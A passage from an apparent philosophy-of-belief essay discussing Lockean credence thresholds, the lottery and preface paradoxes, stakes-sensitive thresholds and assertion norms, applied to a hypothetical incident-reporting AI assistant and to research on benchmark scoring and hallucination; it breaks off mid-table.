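An assistant that makes 1,000 claims therefore needs a threshold of 0.999 to guarantee that they can all be true, which is a demanding standard for incident reports. Suppose it uses 0.99 instead and makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.995. It should expect five of them to be false. The probability that all of them are true is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so its credence that at least one is false is about 0.993. Since this is also above the threshold, the assistant believes each of the 1,000 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. These 1,001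 beliefs cannot all be true, like those of the author in the preface paradox.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only consistency. With 100 claims, a threshold of 0.99 guarantees that they can all be true. But if the claims are independent and their credences are barely above 0.99, the probability that they are all true is only about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The probability is about the same for 1,000 independent claims at 0.999. Such a report contains no contradictions, but it is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

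### Whether to tolerate inconsistency

Foley accepts that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens took a similar view in 1999, when they built a logic of belief on a probability threshold. In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) rejects the Lockean thesis but agrees with them that rational beliefs can be inconsistent.

In his example, a reader receives 100 letters from reliable relatives, each reporting a different death in the family. The reader has a credence of 0.95 in each report, so the expected number of false reports is five. Yet it seems reasonable to believe each letter and to grieve. A trustworthy source then tells the reader that exactly one letter is wrong. The reader's beliefs can no longer all be true, but the credence in each letter has risen from 0.95 to 0.99. If rational beliefs have to be jointly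 consistent, the reader must give up beliefs that have just become better supported. The alternative is that the reader should never have believed the letters, but that standard would rule out almost any large body of beliefs.

Martin Smith, whom Littlejohn discusses, defends consistency with a legal case. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith argues that convicting all 100 would be "tantamount to deliberately convicting an innocent person". By analogy, someone who believes 100 claims while knowing that one is false comes close to believing a known falsehood. Littlejohn replies that knowing that someone in the group is innocent is different from knowing that a particular member is. Each belief should be judged by its own risk of being false, and facts about the whole collection matter only if they change that risk.

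For an AI system, Littlejohn's reply is convincing when different people rely on different claims. Suppose a security team knows that an attacker has broken into exactly one of 1,000 servers, but not which one. An assistant with a threshold of 0.99 says of each server individually that it is clean. An engineer who looks after one server and reads only the answer about it runs a 1 in 1,000 risk that the answer is wrong, which she may accept.

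Suppose a script reads all 1,000 answers, counts zero servers with an intruder and closes the incident. Only one of the assistant's claims is false, but the script's conclusion is certain to be false. The assistant never conjoined its claims, but the script did, and a designer who drops Conjunction as a rule for the assistant can't control what users and programs do with its output.

Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" way of reasoning that some computer scientists working on inference for AI have found attractive. Once a claim passes the threshold, the reasoner treats it as certain until something forces its removal. The script treats the assistant's answers the same way. This shortcut saves bookkeeping but brings back the lottery paradox.

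Makinson prefers to keep Conjunction and count what it costs. The probability that a conjunction is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false:

1 − P(p and q) ≤ (1 − P(p)) + (1 − P(q)).

He compares this to compressing a digital image, which loses a little detail each time but does no harm if the original is sharp and the compression isn't repeated too often. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.90. For 50 claims the guaranteed minimum is 0.50, and for 100 it is zero. It is also zero for the 1,000 claims at 0.999 that the security script combined. If an assistant published its threshold along with its claims, the author of a script could work out how many of them the script can safely combine.

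Makinson tentatively suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when even the smallest inconsistent subset is large and removing the inconsistency would mean giving up a lot. The answers about the servers meet the first condition, since any 999 of them could be true together. They don't clearly meet the second, because the assistant could replace all 1,000 answers with one sentence saying that a single server has an intruder and nothing yet indicates which. Each engineer would lose little, because she could work out the odds for her own server. No single sentence could replace the 1,000 unrelated findings in a long incident report, and deleting findings until an error became unlikely would make the report useless.

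Another complaint is that a threshold gives users no logic to reason with. Wheeler (2005), in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, argues that solving the two paradoxes requires a calculus in which whatever follows from rationally accepted claims is rationally acceptable, and finds that Hawthorne and Bovens's framework lacks one. Part of such a calculus exists. Makinson discusses a set of rules, proposed by Hawthorne, that are safe in the sense that they never lead from premises above a threshold to a conclusion below it. They let a program infer anything that a single claim entails, or conjoin a claim with a certainty. In 2009 Paris and Simmonds found infinitely many safe rules that Hawthorne's set leaves out. But no safe rule can let a program conjoin two arbitrary uncertain claims, which is what programs most often need to do.

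### When the beliefs are closed anyway

For some credences and thresholds, a Lockean believer can always believe the conjunction of their beliefs. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* identifies exactly which, for a finite number of possibilities with nonzero probability. The credences must have what the paper calls a step, a possibility that is more probable than all the less probable ones combined, and there must be at least one less probable possibility. A suitable threshold then yields a deductively closed set of beliefs, which contains everything that follows from the claim that the truth is one of the possibilities at least as probable as the step.

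In the paper's example, four possibilities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. There is a step at 0.6, which is more than the remaining 0.4, and another at 0.3, which is more than the remaining 0.1. The paper counts a credence equal to the threshold as enough for belief. With a threshold of 0.6, the believer believes the first possibility is true. With 0.9, she believes only that one of the first two is true. Both sets of beliefs are closed, but the set at a threshold of 0.65 is not. She would then believe "the first or the third" and "the first or the fourth", which each have a probability of 0.65, but not their conjunction, "the first", which has a probability of 0.6.

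The outage has a step too, though a small one, because 0.27 for the network is slightly more than 0.25 for the release. Under the rule that a credence must exceed the threshold, the assistant's beliefs are as follows:

| Threshold | Denials the assistant believes | Jointly consistent? | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Database, network, release | No | No |
| 0.70 | Network, release | Yes | No |
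| 0.74 | Release | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | None | Yes | Yes |

At 0.70 the assistant rules out the network and the release but does not believe that the database failed, although this follows from the two denials. An engineer who reads both denials will immediately conclude that the database failed, which has a probability of only 0.48. At 0.74 this can't happen, because the assistant rules out only the release. But if one percentage point moved from the network to the release, both would have a probability of 0.26, and no threshold would give a closed set containing anything uncertain. The same is true of a fair lottery, since all the tickets are equally likely.

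The paper also proves that if the strongest belief in a closed set leaves n possibilities open, its probability must be more than n/(n + 1). With ten possible causes open, for example, the assistant would need a credence above 10/11, or about 0.91, that the cause is among them. So closure is easiest to get when the evidence has narrowed the question to a few answers.

Another option is to revise the credences. When the believer accepts a new proposition, the paper's method raises its probability just to the threshold and rescales the others in proportion. If the assistant with a threshold of 0.70 accepts that the database failed, its credences become 0.70 for the database, about 0.16 for the network and about 0.14 for the release. Its beliefs are then closed. This revision is reasonable if new log entries justify a credence of 0.70. Changing the credences only to achieve closure, without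 new evidence, would damage calibration. Hannes Leitgeb's theory of stable belief also preserves closure, using a threshold that depends on the credences.

### Merely statistical evidence

Silva points out that giving up Conjunction does not answer another objection to Sufficiency, which involves only one belief. Littlejohn illustrates it with two cases about a prisoner called Uncle Vic. In one, Aunt Agnes writes that she saw Vic join an attack on a guard. In the other, there is no letter, but Vic was one of N prisoners in the yard, and all but one of them took part in the attack. Suppose the letter justifies a credence of 0.95 that Vic is guilty. If N is 1,000, the headcount justifies a credence of 0.999. Yet most philosophers who discuss such cases think it is reasonable to believe that Vic is guilty, and to blame him, based on the letter but not on the headcount.

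No threshold can reproduce this verdict, because 0.999 meets any threshold that 0.95 meets. Letting the threshold vary between propositions doesn't help, because the proposition is the same in both cases.

Smith explains that if the letter is false, something must account for it, such as a lie or a case of mistaken identity. If Vic was the one prisoner who stayed out, no such explanation is needed, because somebody had to be. On Smith's view, rational belief requires the kind of evidence the letter provides, and rational beliefs are jointly consistent. Littlejohn instead holds that a belief is rational when it is sufficiently likely to be knowledge. Nobody can know what Vic did from a headcount, however large the numbers. But an author can know nearly everything she says in a long book, so Littlejohn can reject beliefs about lottery tickets and still let her believe everything in the book.

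The Lockean can reply that people readily say they think a given ticket will lose when they know only the odds. If "think" and "believe" describe the same state of mind, then ordinary belief can rest on statistics alone. Littlejohn accepts part of this. If he were told that Venus Williams was the favourite in a tennis tournament, he would say "I think Venus will win", but he wouldn't be pleased that she was going to win, as he would be if the matter were settled. He infers that emotions such as pleasure, grief and blame depend on a stronger state than the one people report with "I think". The reply therefore defends the Lockean thesis as an account of thinking something likely, but it doesn't show that a high credence is enough for blame.

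This matters when an assistant makes claims about people. Suppose 99 of the 100 engineers on a shift shared their passwords, and the assistant knows nothing else about any of them. With a threshold of 0.98, it would accuse each of the 100 of breaking the rules, including the one who didn't. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would prevent this, but the problem would return with a larger shift in which all but one engineer shared their passwords. A login record showing one engineer's password in use on two machines at once might justify a lower credence, but it is evidence about her specifically. A designer who wants accusations to rest on that kind of evidence has to require it separately, because a credence doesn't show what evidence it is based on.

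## Thresholds that vary with proposition and context

A threshold looks less arbitrary once we say what it is for. Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst derive it from two numbers, one for how good it is to believe something true and one for how bad it is to believe something false. If these numbers change with the proposition or the context, the threshold changes too.

### Deriving the threshold

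Let T be the score for believing a truth and F the score for believing a falsehood. T is positive, F is negative, and an agent that does not believe a proposition scores 0 for it. An agent with credence P(p) that believes p can expect a score of

P(p) × T + (1 − P(p)) × F.

Believing p is worthwhile when this is greater than 0, which means that P(p) × (T − F) > −F. Dividing by T − F, which is positive, gives P(p) > t, where

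t = −F / (T − F).

If T = 1 and F = −2, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. The outage assistant's credence that the release was not the cause is 0.75, so believing this has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Its credence that the database was not the cause is 0.52, so believing that has an expected score of 0.52 − 0.96 = −0.44, and the assistant should not believe it. At a credence of exactly 2/3, the expected score is 0 and either choice is rational.

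The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, how bad a false belief is, to T, how good a true one is. A designer who chooses a threshold of 0.9 treats a false belief as nine times as bad as a true one is good, and at 0.99 the ratio is 99. If a model's instructions set a penalty for wrong answers, the same arithmetic gives the confidence the model needs before answering.

Dorst uses a fair coin to argue that the value lost by holding a false belief (the size of F) must be greater than the value gained by holding a true one (T). If the loss were smaller, someone could believe both "heads" and "tails" and be certain of a net gain. This requirement puts the threshold for belief above one half.

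Easwaran proved the result first, but he wants to explain credence in terms of belief, the reverse of Dorst's aim. Easwaran's Dr. Truthlove, who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods, is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox.

### What the derivation assumes

Dorst assumes that credences are coherent and that a rational agent chooses the beliefs with the highest expected accuracy by its own credences. He also assumes separability, which means that the score for a set of beliefs is the sum of the scores for its members, and extensionality, which means that the score for a proposition depends only on whether the agent believes it and whether it is true. Every true belief is therefore worth the same amount, T. He places no other requirement on the beliefs in advance, not even consistency or deductive closure. Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher had earlier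 asked what to believe given the value of truth. According to Dorst, they missed the Lockean thesis only because they imposed requirements such as closure from the start.

Without such a requirement, rejecting Conjunction makes sense. Suppose T = 1 and F = −2, and two independent claims each have a credence of 0.75. Each belief then has an expected score of 0.25. The conjunction of the claims has a credence of about 0.56, so believing it as well would lower the expected total by about 0.31.

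An agent that cares only about accuracy also has reason to tolerate beliefs it knows to be inconsistent. Consider again the assistant that reports each of 1,000 servers as clean when exactly one is not. If a true answer scores T = 1 and a false one scores F = −99, the threshold is 0.99. The assistant's answers are then certain to score 999 − 99 = 900, while saying nothing scores 0. The score does not include the harm done when a script combines the answers and closes the incident.

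Dorst argues that the Lockean thesis survives without separability, which seems questionable because the value of a belief may depend on what else one believes. He imagines an agent who considers propositions one at a time. The threshold for the last proposition might depend on the beliefs the agent already has. But the order in which someone considers questions should not affect what it is rational to believe, just as renumbering an exam should not change which answers are rational to give. Dorst concludes that each proposition has a threshold that does not depend on the agent's other beliefs. The argument assumes that adding a true belief always raises the score. A designer who gives no credit to an incident report that contradicts itself would reject that assumption, because a true claim may contradict a false one already in the report. She could avoid any dependence on order by choosing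 all the claims at once.

Dorst thinks extensionality is too strong because no single threshold fits what people say they think. Someone about to toss a coin three times thinks it will land heads at least once, which has a probability of 0.875. The same person may not yet think that a new particle, the "gloson", exists after being told that a study gives a 0.9 chance that it does. If three horses have chances of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 of winning a race, people readily say they think the first will win. A single threshold would have to be below 0.45 to fit the horse example and above 0.9 to fit the particle example.

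Without extensionality, each proposition has its own scores, T_p and F_p, and its own threshold:

t_p = −F_p / (T_p − F_p).

These scores can also change with the context, because inquiries have different purposes. In Dorst's example, learning that a garbage disposal destroys spoons is of little use to a physicist investigating black holes but may be very useful to a detective who wonders how a murderer got rid of a weapon.

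### Steve's lottery tickets

Dorst uses two cases, adapted from the psychologists Windschitl and Wells, to show how a question can change a threshold. In the first, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. Asked "Who do you think will win?", Dorst would say "I think Steve will win", although Steve is more likely to lose. In the second, Peterson holds the other 520 tickets, and Dorst would name Peterson. Steve's chance of winning is 0.48 in both cases. If both answers report beliefs, the threshold for "Steve will win" is below 0.48 in the first case but not in the second.

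Suppose before the question, T = 1 and F = −2 for every claim about who will win or lose. The threshold is 2/3, so the speaker believes neither that Steve will win nor that he will lose. The question presupposes that the speaker has an answer and signals that a wrong answer would not matter much. The penalty for wrongly naming a winner therefore shrinks, which lowers the threshold until some answer meets it.

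| | 520 rivals with one ticket each | One rival with 520 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that Steve will win | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Highest credence in a rival | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Penalty before the question | −2 | −2 |
| Penalty after the question | −0.923 | about −1.08 |
| Threshold after the question | just under 0.48 | just under 0.52 |
| Answer | Steve | Peterson |

In the second case the penalty stops shrinking earlier, because Peterson already qualifies at 0.52.

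The penalty usually shrinks only to a limited extent. If Steve has five tickets and 995 other people have one each, he is still the most likely winner, but the natural reply to "Who do you think will win?" is "I have no idea". Naming Steve would require a threshold no higher than 0.005, and so a penalty at most 1/199 the size of the reward. A speaker who says "I just want your best guess" explicitly asks for a penalty that small, and then "Steve, I guess" is a reasonable reply.

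One could object that the speaker doesn't believe that Steve will win and is only playing along with the question. Dorst replies that people don't play along with "Who are you confident will win?" but say that they aren't confident of anyone. The difference suggests that "think", unlike "confident", expresses a state weak enough for a credence of 0.48.

On this account, when an engineer asks the outage assistant "Which of the three do you think it was?", the threshold for each cause drops to just under 0.48, so the assistant can reply "I think it was the database". Dorst calls beliefs of this kind best guesses. He thinks that flatly asserting "It was the database" requires being sure, so a best guess doesn't support it.

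### A claim and its denial

Thresholds below one half seem to invite contradiction, since a claim and its denial could both have a credence of 0.48 or more. Dorst prevents this by extending the lesson of the coin to unequal scores. Write q for the denial of p. If p is true, an agent with an opinion either gains T_p by believing p or loses |F_q| by believing q. If p is false, the agent either gains T_q or loses |F_p|. Variable Conservativeness requires the possible loss to be greater than the possible gain both times:

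T_p < |F_q| and T_q < |F_p|.

When a question lowers the penalty for wrongly believing p, this condition makes the denial of p harder to believe. In Steve's first case, the penalty for wrongly believing that he will win has shrunk to 0.923, so the reward for rightly believing that he will lose must fall below 0.923. If that reward falls from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty for wrongly believing that he will lose stays at −2, the threshold for "Steve will lose" rises from 0.67 to about 0.69. The speaker's credence that Steve will lose is 0.52, well below that threshold.

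Dorst's Proposition 3 states the general result. If the threshold for p is t_p, the threshold for its denial is greater than 1 − t_p, so believing both never maximizes expected accuracy. There is a short way to see this. The formula for the threshold implies that t_p/(1 − t_p) = |F_p|/T_p, and the same holds for q. Multiplying the two equations gives

[t_p/(1 − t_p)] × [t_q/(1 − t_q)] = (|F_p| × |F_q|) / (T_p × T_q).

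Variable Conservativeness makes the right-hand side greater than 1. The left-hand side is greater than 1 exactly when t_p + t_q > 1. Since coherent credences in p and q add up to 1, they can't both reach thresholds that add up to more than 1. A designer can apply this result without knowing the scores, just by checking that the thresholds for each claim and its denial add up to more than 1.

The result depends on credences being coherent, which requires the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. If Steve's thresholds for a claim and its negation are 0.48 and 0.53, credences of 0.50 and 0.55 exceed their respective thresholds, so Steve would count as believing both. Those credences sum to 1.05, which is about the average sum of Jev's credences in a claim and its negation.

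Proposition 3 also does not stop an agent from believing two incompatible claims when neither is the negation of the other. Suppose the outage assistant lowers its threshold for each cause to 0.26. It then believes both that the database caused the outage (0.48) and that the network did (0.27), although only one cause can be right. A fixed threshold of one half or more would have prevented this. Lowering the threshold only until one answer qualifies would also have prevented it, unless two answers tie for the highest credence. If the database and the network both had a credence of 0.4, any common threshold would admit both or neither.

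For larger sets, the sum that gave the minimum fixed threshold also works with unequal ones. An agent whose beliefs must exceed their thresholds never believes all of n claims that cannot all be true if

t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n ≥ n − 1.

The thresholds for two rival causes must add up to at least 1, so a threshold of 0.47 for the database requires a threshold of at least 0.53 for the network. The thresholds for the three denials must add up to at least 2. Variable Conservativeness guarantees a large enough sum only for a claim and its denial.

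Variable thresholds also don't guarantee the part of deductive closure that a fixed threshold does, so someone can believe "It will rain and snow" without believing "It will snow". Finally, Proposition 3 applies only within a single context. If the question had been "Do you think Steve will win or lose?", Dorst would have answered that Steve will lose.

### Beliefs as bets

Another defence of the Lockean thesis appeals to betting losses instead of accuracy. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, sets out a version that Daniel Rothschild published in 2021. Suppose an agent has threshold t and, for every proposition p, is offered a bet that returns $1 if p is true. The agent will pay t dollars for the bet if it believes p, and will sell the bet for t dollars if it doesn't. A set of beliefs is irrational if a bookmaker can make a Dutch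 book from such bets.

Suppose an agent believes all three denials about the outage, exactly two of which are true. With a threshold of 0.7, it pays $2.10 for three bets and collects $2.00, so it loses 10 cents whatever happens. With a threshold of 0.6, it pays $1.80 and gains 20 cents. The agent breaks even at two thirds, which is also the lowest threshold that guarantees consistency for three claims. The betting results therefore count against the inconsistent beliefs at 0.7 but not at 0.6.

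Rothschild proved that an agent avoids a guaranteed loss exactly when some coherent set of credences fits its beliefs, assigning at least t to everything it believes and at most t to everything else. This is convenient for testing language models because the test needs only a model's yes-or-no beliefs and a threshold, without measuring its credences. Rooyakkers extends the approach to plans for changing one's beliefs. An agent should plan that, if it learns E, it will believe the propositions whose probability given E is high enough.

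Rothschild's theorem uses one threshold for all propositions, but half of it still holds when thresholds vary. An agent with coherent credences that follows the Lockean rule buys bets only at prices up to its credence and sells them only at prices at or above it. By its own credences, each bet has an expected value of zero or more, so no combination of them can guarantee a loss. Varying the thresholds does not change this, as long as the credences stay the same.

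### Whether a movable threshold says anything

Dorst himself raises the objection that the Lockean thesis may rule nothing out if any threshold can apply to any proposition on any day. Someone who believes in glosons on Mondays but not on Tuesdays could claim to have a low threshold on Mondays and a high one on Tuesdays.

Taken alone, the formal theory excludes very little. It can count any set of beliefs as rational, provided the set never includes both a proposition and its denial and contains nothing with a credence of zero. One can set the threshold for each belief in the set just below its credence, and set all the other thresholds high enough that no other proposition counts as believed.

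Dorst replies that nobody can pick thresholds freely, because they follow from the value of truth and the penalty for error, which depend on the question under discussion. This reply works only if there is an independent account of how questions affect that value and penalty, and Dorst's account is partial. Since the penalty shrinks until some answer qualifies, the threshold for naming a winner depends on the credences it is supposed to sort. In effect, the speaker gives the most probable answer unless it is too improbable. Dorst's examples show that 0.48 can be enough and that 0.005 normally isn't, but he doesn't say where between them the limit lies.

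The thesis rules out more if a designer fixes the thresholds before she sees the credences. Suppose the thresholds depend only on the question and how harmful an error would be. Two answers to the same question that would be equally harmful if wrong then have the same threshold, and an assistant breaks the rule if it asserts the less probable answer while withholding the more probable one. Smolin and Wilder similarly restricted their statistical model to one threshold per decision prompt.

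### The cost of a mistake

Thresholds may also vary with what happens if the belief is false. Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011) describes two lunches. In both, Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. Sarah can't tell these two apart by sight, but she can recognise the tuna sandwich in the middle. At one lunch her guest has no allergies, and she offers the sandwich on the right. At the other, her nephew has a severe peanut allergy, and she gives him the tuna. Her evidence is the same at both, but it is natural to say that she knows which sandwich is almond butter only at the first lunch.

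The claim that practical matters like these can affect whether someone knows something is called pragmatic encroachment. Some philosophers explain it by saying that to believe something is to be confident enough to act on it. Suppose serving the almond butter sandwich is better than serving tuna by g, and serving peanut butter by mistake is worse than serving tuna by L. Comparing expected losses, as for the database repair, shows that Sarah should serve the sandwich on the right when her credence that it is almond butter exceeds

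L / (L + g).

With g = 1, a mild disappointment of L = 4 gives a threshold of 0.8, and a disaster of L = 10,000 gives about 0.9999. If Sarah's credence is 0.99, she has the belief at the first lunch but not at the second. The formula is the one for accuracy, with g in place of T and −L in place of F, but the scores now measure consequences.

A mistaken belief can harm the person it is about. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, quote a case in which you resist the temptation to drink at a reception, but a guest spills wine on your sleeve. At home your spouse smells the wine and concludes that you have started drinking again. On some encroachment views, your spouse needs more evidence for this belief because of the harm it would do if false. A designer could apply the same reasoning to an assistant that is about to accuse an engineer of sharing her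 password.

Ross and Schroeder accept pragmatic encroachment for the sake of argument but reject explaining it with a stakes-dependent threshold. One of their objections is that such a threshold makes beliefs unstable. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it for a penny. If someone offered her that bet, the threshold would rise above her credence and she would stop believing it. Low gains raise the threshold just as high losses do. If Sarah is eating alone and gradually stops caring whether she gets almond butter or tuna, the gain g approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1, and she loses her belief about what is in the sandwich.

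Propositions that affect no decision are also a problem. Ross and Schroeder's example is that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. For almost everyone, acting as if this is true is never a mistake, because whether it is true makes no difference to what they should do. Any credence would therefore be high enough for belief. The same goes for its denial, so a rational person would believe both. In the formula, L and g are both 0, so the threshold is undefined. Proposition 3 doesn't apply, because it requires the loss to be greater than the gain.

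A 2005 version of the view adds that belief requires a credence above 0.5. This prevents the contradiction, but Ross and Schroeder think 0.5 is too low. In their example, Flip knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads. Under the 2005 rule, he has to believe that the next such penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads, though he could surely suspend judgment. A designer who derives thresholds from stakes therefore needs a separate minimum threshold, which should be well above 0.5 for claims that nobody has asked about.

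### Keeping a belief without relying on it

Ross and Schroeder propose that believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning, which a person can override when a mistake would have serious consequences. They distinguish this from merely acting as if it were true. In their example, Renzo is choosing between two trains to return a DVD on time. He takes each train's fare as settled, although fares sometimes change. If he considered every such possibility, the shop would close before he decided. Suppose he does consider the 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket. He will still choose the same train, so he acts as if the scanner will accept the ticket, but he hasn't relied on this as a premise, because his calculation includes the case in which it is false.

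On this account, Sarah can keep her belief about the sandwich when her nephew arrives and not rely on it. Pragmatic encroachment still follows, because Ross and Schroeder hold that having a belief in mind is justified only when it is rational to treat it as true in the situation at hand. Weatherson, who proposed the 2005 rule, has also moved in this direction. In *Knowledge* (2024), he says his earlier work was wrong to identify beliefs with something computed from the outputs of deliberation, and should have focused on its inputs.

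When the engineer mentions customer data, the outage assistant could delete "the release did not cause the outage" from its notes because the threshold has risen, and derive it again when the stakes fall. Or it could keep the note and mark it as unsafe for this decision. Keeping the note needs less recomputation, but the assistant has to notice the high stakes each time it uses the note.

Ross and Schroeder raise a further objection, which also applies to fixed thresholds. Someone who believes a falsehood is wrong about it, but someone with a credence of 0.99 in it can protest that she never took a stand and only thought it very likely. Dorst answers with an analogy to exam grades. A student who scores 98 and gets an A has the best possible grade but not the best possible score, even though the grade depends only on the score. Similarly, one can judge the same state of mind as a belief or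 as a credence. In any case, an assistant that has written "It was not the release" without qualification cannot make this protest, because that assertion takes a stand.

### Loose speech

Moss offers a rival account in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019), on which talk of belief is often loose. At two minutes past three, people say "It's three o'clock", which is strictly false but close enough for most purposes. Similarly, on Moss's account, fully believing something strictly requires certainty, but people describe someone as believing it when her credence is so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter for the conversation. When the stakes rise, the difference starts to matter and the loose description is no longer acceptable. On this account, neither Sarah's state of mind nor the strict standard for belief changes between the two lunches. Moss returned to the subject in *How to Do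 Without Encroachment* (2024).

Loose speech may also explain why conjunctions cause trouble. Certainties are closed under conjunction, so strict beliefs are too. A gap of 0.001 between an author's confidence and certainty may be negligible for each of 1,000 statements in a book, but together the gaps are large enough that nobody would call the author nearly certain that every statement is true.

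The loose-speech account fits high thresholds better than low ones. Rounding 0.99 up to certainty is like rounding two minutes past three down to three o'clock, but 0.48 is far from 1. A defender of the account would probably have to say that "think" in "I think Steve will win" expresses a guess and not a full belief, whereas Dorst counts such a guess as an ordinary belief.

### Evidence and practical reasons

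Many philosophers think that stakes are the wrong kind of consideration to affect belief. If someone offers you money to believe that it will rain, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. Leary argues that those who count such offers as genuine reasons for belief can explain the encroachment cases the same way. High stakes give Sarah a practical reason to withhold belief but don't change how much evidence she needs to be justified. She ought, in a practical or all-things-considered sense, to withhold belief, but she would violate no epistemic standard by believing.

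Quanbeck and Worsnip agree with encroachment theorists that practical considerations can shift a kind of threshold, but they explain the shift differently. On a permissivist view, the same evidence can make it reasonable either to believe something or to suspend judgment. Practical considerations can then help to decide between the two without changing what the evidence permits.

This dispute matters less for an assistant deciding what to assert. Asserting is an action, and nobody doubts that the likely harm is relevant to whether one should act. The assistant can therefore raise its threshold to protect customer data, whatever the right theory of belief is. But Ross and Schroeder note that philosophers widely think confidence should depend on the evidence alone. If the assistant also lowered its credence that the release was harmless from 0.75 to 0.6 because of the danger, it would count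 the danger twice. Any later decision based on 0.6 would then rely on a credence that misrepresents the evidence, even if no customer data was at risk.

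## From a probability to an asserted claim

Suppose the outage assistant has a credence of 0.8 that last night's backup completed, and an engineer who is about to wipe a disk asks whether it did. With a threshold of 0.75, the assistant should believe that the backup completed, but that doesn't settle what it should tell the engineer. People keep most of their beliefs to themselves, and they sometimes assert what they don't believe. Those who hear an assertion may also act on it without seeing the evidence.

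### What a speaker needs before asserting

Philosophers disagree about the norm of assertion, the rule for when an assertion is proper. Timothy Williamson argued in 1996 that one should assert only what one knows. This explains why it is odd to tell a lottery player "Your ticket lost" when you know only the odds, and why "The backup completed, but I don't know that it did" sounds wrong. Under this norm, a credence of 0.8 would not normally justify a flat "The backup completed". No higher threshold would reproduce the norm either, because even a credence of 0.999 based on lottery odds isn't knowledge. If a calibrated assistant makes 100 flat claims at 0.8, about 20 are false. Those 20 break the norm, since nobody can know a falsehood, and the assistant can't tell which they are. It could still say that the backup probably completed, if it knows that this is probable.

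A weaker norm permits a speaker to assert whatever she justifiably believes, even if it turns out to be false. The assistant may then say that the backup completed, provided that the logs support a probability of 0.8 and that 0.8 is enough for belief. Jennifer Lackey's 2007 variant requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim. In her example, a teacher's religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but she teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertions are proper. This variant suits AI systems well because it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything.

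The least demanding of these norms is to assert only what one believes. The assistant satisfies this norm if 0.8 exceeds its belief threshold, however it arrived at 0.8. Suppose a badly calibrated model assigns 0.8 to claims that are true only half the time. The belief norm lets the model assert them all, so a designer who adopts it has to require calibration separately.

Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst defend the belief norm in *Assertion Is Weak* (2022) and combine it with the low threshold that Dorst thinks belief requires. Dorst had earlier held that flatly asserting something requires being sure of it. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that believing and asserting both involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, so a claim with weak support can be worth making if it is informative enough. On this view, a credence of 0.8, or perhaps lower, is enough for a flat claim in many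 conversations.

People do often talk this way. Asked where a colleague is, someone may say "She's at lunch" after only glancing at the clock. Such weak assertions are safe only if the listener or reader knows how weak they are. A listener can hear the speaker's tone, knows how people in the office talk, and can ask "Are you sure?" A script that reads "backup completed" has no such way to judge how weak the assertion is.

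The Moore's paradox experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some evidence about which norm language models attribute to speakers. Most of the models objected to "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" mainly when the speaker was sincere. That fits any norm that requires belief, including the knowledge norm, since knowing something normally involves believing it. It fits Lackey's norm less well, because a speaker with good evidence of rain would satisfy that norm even if she didn't believe it was raining. Separating the knowledge norm from the belief norm would require testing sentences like "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". The experiment concerns the models' judgments of other speakers, and a model can recognise a norm but break it in its own answers.

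Whether chatbots make assertions at all is disputed. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn say that to make assertions, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to penalize it. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find strong considerations on both sides and propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, drawing on how children come to make assertions.

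A designer can hold an assistant's output to a norm whether the output is an assertion, a proto-assertion or neither. If an engineer wipes a disk because the assistant wrongly reported that the backup completed, she loses the same data in each case. The company that deploys the assistant can usually be sanctioned even if the assistant cannot.

### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking a guess can gain points but never lose them, so tuning a model for high scores encourages it to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

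A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how such marking can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

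Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the model has credence c in its answer, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when c > t. The target is thus the threshold already derived from the values of true and false beliefs, with T = 1 and F = −t/(1 − t). For the assistant's credence of 0.8, the rule gives these results:

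| Target | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
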